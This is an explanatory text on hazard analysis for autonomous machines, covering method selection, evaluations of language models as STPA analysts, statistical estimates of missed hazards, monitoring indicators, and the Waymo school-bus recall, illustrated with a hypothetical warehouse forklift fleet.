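In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues reviewed 92 papers. They consider it unclear whether existing methods can capture the complex failures of AI-driven systems, and they recommend extending the classical methods with techniques such as simulation and continuous risk assessment. The table below matches methods to the six kinds of hazard. The matches are judgements based on how the methods work and on published examples, because none of the comparisons above sorted its findings by kind of hazard.

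| Kind of hazard | Start with | Then add | What analysts may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | HAZOP with guidewords for perception | A survey of the surroundings, and tests by posture, distance and light | Conditions that nobody thought to vary |
| Learned errors | FMEA of how developers made the model | Tests that change one thing at a time | Misleading cues that nobody suspects |
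| Unsafe decisions | STPA | Simulation of each fallback at the worst moment | Physical contact that involves no command, as with the ladder |
| Interaction hazards | STPA that includes operators, bystanders and managers | Observation of people at work | Habits that people form after months beside the machine |
| Emergent hazards | HAZOP of messages, with "all at once" as a guideword | Simulation of the whole fleet | Shared dependencies that the simulation leaves out |
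| Changes in behaviour | STPA of the people who approve updates | Repeated tests of each new version | Slow changes that nobody measures |

Fault trees don't appear in the table because they start from an unwanted event that the analyst already knows.

### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can draft a list of hazards quickly and cheaply. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software in which models complete parts of an STPA, and reports high accuracy on real analyses by engineers and researchers. This is good evidence that models can save people routine work, but weaker evidence that they would find hazards missing from those analyses.

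Earlier studies mostly covered single cases or systems, so *SAFARI* (2026) tests several leading models on real HARA documents from the car industry. The models have to reason about hazards, rate their severity, exposure and controllability, and write safety goals. These ratings depend on judgement, as they did for the picker kneeling between two racks, so the rating in a company's document isn't always the only defensible one.

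In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results vary. In their tool, a model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates four empty entries for each command, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip a type. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no entries for it.

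Researchers ran five models on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The model that listed the fewest unsafe control actions averaged 45 per system, and the one that listed the most averaged 183. Repeated runs of the same model differed much less. When the researchers changed the random seed for four of the models, the standard deviation was at most 12% of the average in 11 of 12 cases. An engineer who gets similar lists from three runs of one model has therefore learned little about what that model leaves out.

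Safety engineers have not independently checked how many entries are real, distinct hazards, so the longest list may not be the best. Checking 183 entries at two minutes each would take about six hours. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Tetteh and colleagues report that models typically cite safety standards that don't exist or don't apply, write constraints too vague to test and express too much confidence. They wrote 20 difficult requests to provoke such errors. Giving the models 21 specific rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The scores measure how carefully a model writes an analysis, not how many hazards it finds. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) suggests that knowledge graphs, which store explicit links between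 facts, could help engineers spot invented references by tracing each generated item to its evidence.

The software around the model can also introduce errors. When one model's answers broke off in eight places, the tool recorded those entries as "not applicable". It also logged the interruptions, but an engineer who doesn't read the log could mistake an unexamined command for a safe one.

In a further experiment, the models analysed the tool itself. Tetteh and colleagues had derived eight safeguards for it, such as keeping a record of every request to a model. Two strong models together mentioned all eight, and a weaker pair mentioned three. The researchers conclude that the model's ability is the limiting factor. However, the instructions to both pairs already contained the eight safeguards, so this was not a clean test of whether the models could find them on their own. Without such instructions,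 the weaker pair mentioned six in the main run and an average of 4.7 over three runs. An earlier experiment had suggested that models mentioned all eight only when given the fullest instructions, but the researchers report that this result disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

Blind tests with famous accidents would be even less convincing for models than for people, because the investigators' report was probably in the model's training data. For now, engineers should finish their own list of hazards before they look at a model's. They can then count the hazards the model adds, and they are less likely to accept its list as complete.

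### Estimating the total from two teams' lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. An analyst can apply the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to two lists of hazards.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in the warehouse and a second team finds 30, of which 20 are also on the first list. The first team has therefore found two thirds of the second team's hazards. If it has found two thirds of all the hazards, there are 60 in total. In general:

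Estimated total = first team's hazards × second team's hazards ÷ hazards in common

In this example, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 hazards. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so they have probably missed about 10. Even when every assumption holds, chance makes the estimate rough, and the true total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently, that the machine and the scope stay the same, and that someone matches the two lists correctly. It also assumes that all hazards are about equally easy to find, which is rarely true. The warehouse could have 100 hazards and still produce the same two lists:

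| Hazards | Actual number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 40 | 32 | 24 | About 19 |
| Hard to notice | 60 | 8 | 6 | About 1 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Both teams find the easy hazards, which makes the overlap between their lists large and the estimate of missed hazards too low. For example, the teams might believe they had missed 10 hazards when they had missed 50. Similar training or guidewords have the same effect, because they lead both teams to look in the same places.

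Matching can distort the estimate in either direction. For the same hazard, one team may write "truck brakes late near racks" and the other "detector misses kneeling picker". If the person comparing the lists recognised only 10 of the 20 shared hazards, the estimate would double to 120. Software doesn't remove this problem. When Tetteh and colleagues matched entries by shared words, they found fewer matches than when they compared meanings, with a gap of 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry.

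The totals that Sulaman and colleagues give for the collision avoidance study lead to an estimate of 21 × 22 ÷ 13, or about 36 hazards, of which the analysts found 30. But their table matches 13 FMEA hazards with only 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA entries each cover two FMEA entries. If each such pair of FMEA entries counts as one hazard, the FMEA list shrinks from 21 to 19 and the estimate becomes 19 × 22 ÷ 11, or 38. The estimated number missed then rises from about six to eight.

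Neither analyst found any hazard that the researchers classified as human error, which is a more serious gap. The researchers suggest that the system involves little human input, but it warns the driver before it brakes, and a driver could come to rely on it. Capture-recapture can't reveal a whole category of hazards that both analysts overlooked.

Two runs of one language model are a particularly poor substitute for two teams. When Tetteh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash analyse their tool, it produced the same 128 unsafe control actions with each of three random seeds. The formula would estimate from any two of those runs that the total is 128 and none were missed, yet another model listed about 250 for the same tool.

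A capture-recapture estimate also applies only to the scope that the teams examined. If the warehouse opens a cold store the following month, the estimate of 10 missed hazards does not include new ones such as fog at its door.

### Estimating how often something new will appear

An analyst can use a fleet's logs to estimate how often the trucks still meet new types of situation. Suppose the analyst sorts 10,000 logged situations into types, such as "person kneeling at a rack" or "pallet left in an aisle", and finds that 40 types occurred exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next situation will be of a new type is then 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%.

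If the analyst removed each situation from the log in turn and looked for its type among the rest, the type would be missing for exactly 40 of the 10,000 situations. The next situation is in much the same position as one that has just been removed, so the chance that its type is new is also about 40 in 10,000.

The warehouse trucks meet people 1,000 times a day. If each encounter counts as a situation, a 0.4% probability of a new type means they will meet about four new types a day at first. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous these will be, because a new design of trolley and a child who has wandered in from the car park each count as one new type.

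The calculation assumes that situations are independent, come from an unchanging mix and are logged correctly. Hazards that are hard to notice break the last assumption. When a truck fails to detect a cleaner leaning into a deep bin, it logs an empty aisle, which is one of the most common types of situation. A detector that is worse at recognising people in unusual positions therefore makes the warehouse appear more familiar.

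Repeated records cause a similar error. If two trucks pass every scene and both log it, no type will occur exactly once and the estimate will fall to zero. The analyst should merge records of the same scene before counting types. The types also need fixed definitions, because the estimate depends on how broad they are. An analyst who uses only "person" and "no person" will soon stop finding new types.

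Even a perfect log from ten days in July can't show what will happen in December, when situations will include dark coats, wet floors and low sun. The chance of meeting something new may then be much higher than 0.4%. A separate estimate for each season and shift is safer than one for the whole year.

### What hours without an injury can prove

The accident-free record that managers often regard as the best evidence of safety puts an upper limit on the injury rate. By the *rule of three*, if nobody has been injured in n hours, the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ n injuries per hour.

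The rule is derived by assuming that injuries occur at a constant average rate r. The probability of having none in n hours is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A rate above about 3/n would produce no injuries in n hours less than 5% of the time, so the analyst treats it as ruled out. The rule also works roughly for trials. For the 20 successful drone flights described earlier, it gives an upper limit of 15% on the failure rate, close to the exact figure of 14%.

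To show that the trucks injure no more than one person per million truck-hours, the warehouse would need 3 million hours without an injury. Twenty trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulate 100,000 hours, so this would take 30 years. One injury in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 years. After a first year without injuries, the warehouse could rule out only rates above about three injuries a year.

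The rule assumes that someone records every injury. If workers report only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. Some injuries are also hard to connect with a truck, such as a back strain that comes from jumping out of its way but only starts to hurt two days later.

The limit also assumes that the injury rate stays constant. If 1% of truck-hours are foggy, a year without injuries includes only 1,000 foggy hours, and the upper limit on the injury rate in fog is one per 333 hours. Software updates can also change the rate. With four updates a year, each version runs for about 25,000 hours, which supports a limit of only one injury per 8,300 hours. An engineer can count hours from older versions only with evidence that later updates left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

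Near misses are more frequent than injuries, so they provide evidence sooner. But to estimate an injury rate from them, the analyst has to know how many near misses occur per injury, and that ratio may differ between a truck that brakes late and one that never detects the person.

### A stopping rule that an assessor can check

The Stuttgart students who built fault trees handed in their work half an hour early, presumably because they felt finished. An assessor can't check that feeling, so the warehouse could instead write down a stopping rule before the analysis begins, with conditions such as these (the thresholds are only suggestions).

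1. Two teams use different methods on the same scope statement. They hand in dated lists before they see each other's work or any list from a language model.
2. A third person matches the lists by a written rule and calculates the number of missed hazards twice, first accepting all doubtful matches and then rejecting them. The higher result must be less than 10% of the known hazards.
3. The assessor plants 30 hazards in the description of the site, based on accidents and near misses elsewhere. For example, the maintenance schedule might mention someone on a ladder. The two teams together must find all 30.
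4. In each shift and season, no more than 10 in 10,000 situations are the only ones of their type. The count comes from ceiling cameras that people review, not from the trucks' own logs.
5. A new analyst then spends two days on the merged list and finds no further hazard that could kill someone.

The two teams in the earlier example would fail the second condition, because 10 missed hazards is 20% of the 50 they have found. They would no longer be independent if they merged their lists and continued together, but a third team could make a fresh list to compare with the merged one. If it found 30 hazards and 28 were already among the 50, the estimated total would be 50 × 30 ÷ 28, or about 54. The three teams would then have found 52 and missed about two, which would meet the condition if the doubtful matches made little difference.

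In the third condition, the assessor can deliberately plant hazards that are hard to notice, which addresses the main weakness of capture-recapture. If the teams find all 30 planted hazards, the rule of three suggests that they miss no more than about 10% of hazards of similar difficulty. This estimate applies to the real hazards only if the planted ones are as hard to find.

The fourth condition needs recordings from the site, which the warehouse can collect while people still drive the trucks. The recordings have to cover a full year to include every season. If the company wants to start sooner, it can restrict the autonomous trucks to the shifts and seasons it has already recorded. Injury-free hours aren't among the conditions because no warehouse could collect enough of them before opening.

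A company could still manipulate the rule by defining hazards too broadly. A team that writes "truck hits person" as a single hazard will have a short list that is easy to match, so its estimate of missed hazards will be low. To check for this, the assessor should pick ten entries at random and ask what would prevent each one. If "truck hits person" needs different safeguards for kneeling pickers, wet floors and late commands, the team has to split the entry and repeat the count.

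## Keeping the hazard analysis valid after deployment

Even a hazard analysis that the assessor has accepted rests on assumptions about floors, people, software and staff, all of which change after opening day. A yearly review could find a change months too late, so for each main assumption the analyst should define something the company will measure while the trucks work, with a threshold and a response agreed in advance.

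### Three indicators for the forklift

These indicators use the warehouse's invented figures.

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera system misses 1 person in 1,000 | People whom the scanner found but the camera system did not report, as checked by staff on the recordings | 15 in a week | All trucks keep to 1 m/s until engineers have explained the misses |
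| A truck at 2 m/s can stop within the scanner's 2.5-metre zone | Deceleration in the brake test that each truck performs every 8 hours | Below 1.6 m/s² | The truck keeps to 1 m/s until a technician has checked it |
| The remote operator answers within a few minutes | Number of trucks waiting for her at once | Four | The fleet manager gives out no new jobs and parks moving trucks clear of the exits |

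At 1,000 encounters a day, the assumed miss rate produces about seven misses a week. Even if nothing has changed, the count will reach 15 by chance about once in three years. If the miss rate doubles, the count will reach 15 in about 43% of weeks, so the company has roughly a 90% chance of noticing within four weeks. A threshold of 10 would usually reveal the change in the first week, but it would give a false alarm every six weeks or so, and staff would learn to ignore it. These odds assume that misses are unrelated, but one foggy morning can produce several, so false alarms will be somewhat more common. The count leaves out anyone the scanner also missed, and finding those people still requires ceiling cameras.

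The brake threshold can include a margin because the analyst knows the minimum safe deceleration. With half a second of reaction time, a truck moving at 2 m/s has to brake at 1.33 m/s² or more to stop within 2.5 metres. At 1.6 m/s² it stops in 2.25 metres, so an alarm at that threshold leaves a quarter of a metre to spare. The truck should calculate its deceleration from the scanner's distance to a fixed rack, because a sliding wheel can stop turning before the truck stops moving.

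When four trucks are waiting, the last may wait up to 12 minutes. By then the operator is too busy to decide how to respond, so the fleet manager has to respond automatically. During the San Francisco blackout, people at Waymo took nearly an hour to make that decision.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls measures of this kind *safety performance indicators*. Each one links a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, either the claim is false or its evidence is inadequate, and the company has to correct the machine or the argument. An ordinary performance figure isn't linked to a claim, so it can improve while the safety case is still wrong. For example, camera misses might fall from an average of 12 a week to 11 when the safety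 case depends on an average of seven.

The standard leaves companies to choose their own indicators and thresholds, so an assessor should ask what events would cross each threshold. A limit of 100 camera misses a week would look like monitoring but almost never trigger a response. Indicators can also test whether the list of hazards is complete. The warehouse could count near misses whose cause is not in the analysis, and reopen the analysis after a single one.

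### The Waymo school-bus recall

Waymo's robotaxis had long followed a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

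Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, shortly after the company deployed the release widely. Engineers investigated the rising rate of such events in October and identified the rule as the cause. Waymo installed an urgent update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December. It reported no collisions and 12 citations. The company was therefore measuring the right events, but its cars kept driving around school buses for the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update.

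Waymo was quicker to restrict its cars after other problems. When it found that they might drive into standing water, it tightened their weather limits while still developing a fix, according to NHTSA (2026). After trouble in construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it had found the causes, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). Such limits protect people even if the engineers' first explanation is wrong, but only while the limits are in force. Waymo began to resume freeway driving nine days after it started installing the construction-zone update. In November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a closure.

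### Whether the school-bus fix worked

Waymo's chief safety officer claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, Austin's school district reported five incidents after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said updates were in place. These incidents are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo only began to install it that day.

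Later counts are more informative. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025), mentions 19 incidents documented by late November. The total was 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, so about five incidents seem to have happened after the whole fleet had the update. The district had earlier reported an average of 1.5 a week, which would give about eight in the five or six school weeks between the two counts. The update may have helped, but the difference between eight and five could easily be due to chance.

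On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and to identify the causes of the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate, and at the start of December it still listed the query as open, with no further activity.

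Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* reports that Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

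NHTSA's statement that the majority of incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against the update than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, whereas almost a year passed between the update and the query. If there were 15 incidents before the update was complete and 25 after, most would have happened after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by about 70%. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an unsigned blog post. They would also need to know how often the cars met school buses.

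Waymo's figure can be checked in a similar way. The 12 citations in the recall report fell within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. If there were none in roughly 20 school weeks after March, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 a week, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. That would be a large improvement, provided the cars still met as many buses and the authorities still issued citations as readily. Citations also depend on someone recording the pass. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people witnessing the passes. If the improvement dates from March, the November update probably doesn't explain most of it.

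**A software fix depends on a hypothesis about what caused the failure, and field data must be able to refute that hypothesis.** The yielding rule may well have caused the passes in the autumn, and the update may have removed that cause without preventing passes that had other causes. According to the NTSB, in the Austin event of 12 January a remote agent wrongly told a stopped car that the bus had no active signals, which suggests a different cause.

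Engineers can test the explanation by replaying recorded encounters with only the yielding rule changed. They need results from the road to find out whether the cars now stay stopped, and they should write down beforehand which result would show that the fix was inadequate. For example, Waymo could have claimed that its cars would pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses, with passes counted from the buses' own cameras. About 3,000 encounters without a pass would support that claim. If a car passed a bus during those encounters, the company would keep its cars off the road when school buses were running until it had found the cause. The claim that the cars are better than human drivers is harder to test because it needs a reliable rate for both. Koopman's rough estimate is that the cars were perhaps ten times worse.

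### Changes that should reopen the analysis

Koopman also asked whether the cars had been passing buses all along or had only started in the autumn of 2025. He argued that if the behaviour was new, the miles driven on earlier software had not predicted safety around school buses. Waymo's filing indicates that it was new. A company should therefore reopen its analysis before making a significant change, without waiting for an indicator to reach its threshold.

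| Change | Entries to reopen |
|---|---|
| Retraining the detector | Every entry that uses its reports, including the planner's decisions, and the miss rates in the fault tree |
| A new or relocated sensor | Blind spots, stopping distances and causes that could defeat several sensors |
| A new site | The scope statement and the survey of the surroundings, then every entry that depends on a place, floor, light level or group of people |
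| More trucks | Everything the trucks share, such as aisles, chargers, the network and the operator |
| Fewer remote staff | Waiting times, handovers and every safeguard that needs an answer from a person |

To find these entries quickly, the analyst has to record what each one relies on, such as a software version, a sensor's position or the number of trucks, and then search for those that mention whatever has changed. This search can miss hazards in functions that use a changed output. When Waymo changed its predictions, for example, the hazard appeared in an old rule that used them. The analyst therefore also has to follow the changed output through the control structure to every function that receives it.

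Suppose the truck's planner has an old rule to move out of the way of anyone who has stood beside the truck for ten seconds. The rule seldom applied because the detector used to lose track of people who stood still. The retrained detector keeps track of them and does better in every test. As a result, the truck now drives off while a picker is leaning across its pallet to read a label. The hazard analysis entry for "resume travel" needs attention, but an engineer who reopened only the entry for "detect people" would see only improvement.

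Adding ten trucks to a fleet of 20 changes much of the fleet analysis, even if the trucks themselves are unchanged. The number of pairs of trucks rises from 190 to 435. If requests arrive at random, the average wait for the operator triples from 1.5 to 4.5 minutes, and in a blackout the last truck waits 87 minutes instead of 57. The thresholds also need revising. If encounters increase in proportion to the fleet, an unchanged detector will miss ten or eleven people a week, and the limit of 15 a week will cause a false alarm about every nine weeks.

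The record of dependencies will have gaps, so a reviewer should also check 30 entries chosen at random from those the search left out. If the change affects none of them, it probably affects no more than about 10% of the rest, by the rule of three. Searching won't help with changes that nobody announces, such as staff starting to stack cartons at waist height, so the company depends on its indicators to detect those.

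### Machines that adapt themselves

A forklift truck that lowers its own speed after a weak brake test is a simple *self-adaptive system*, meaning it changes its behaviour while running in response to changes in itself or its surroundings. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) divide such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which adjusts it. They criticise earlier methods for looking for hazards only in the managed part, although the managing part can also make wrong adjustments. Their extension of STPA includes both parts in the control structure and sorts adaptations by the assurance they need. The forklift examples here are invented.

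| Type | Adaptation | Forklift example | Assurance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't affect safety functions | Sends maintenance data less often | Evidence that it doesn't affect them |
| I | Chooses among options that are safe in all expected conditions | Slows from 1 to 0.5 m/s | Analysis of every option before use |
| II | Chooses among preset options that are safe only in some conditions | Returns to 2 m/s on a dry floor | The same analysis, plus a check of the conditions before each switch |
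| III | Uses options that nobody could list or show to be safe beforehand | Works out a new way to pass people | An assessment by the machine while it runs |

By this classification, slowing down can require much less evidence than speeding up. Before the truck returns to 2 m/s, it has to confirm that the floor is dry. If its moisture sensor is dirty, the managing part may follow its rules exactly and still choose a speed at which the truck can't stop in time. The check can also go out of date within seconds if the truck drives from a dry aisle onto the wet floor by the dock. An analyst can find both problems by treating "raise the speed limit" as a command and asking when giving it or leaving it in force would be unsafe.

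Diemert and Weber applied their method to three systems described in other papers. This shows that engineers can use it, but not that it finds hazards an ordinary STPA would miss. They also limit it to the design stage, so the machine must handle the hardest part of Type III itself. EU law already restricts such adaptations, and caution is also justified on technical grounds, because the truck would have to assess a new way of passing people using its own description of the scene. If that description omits a kneeling picker, its check will not rule out a manoeuvre that would hit her.
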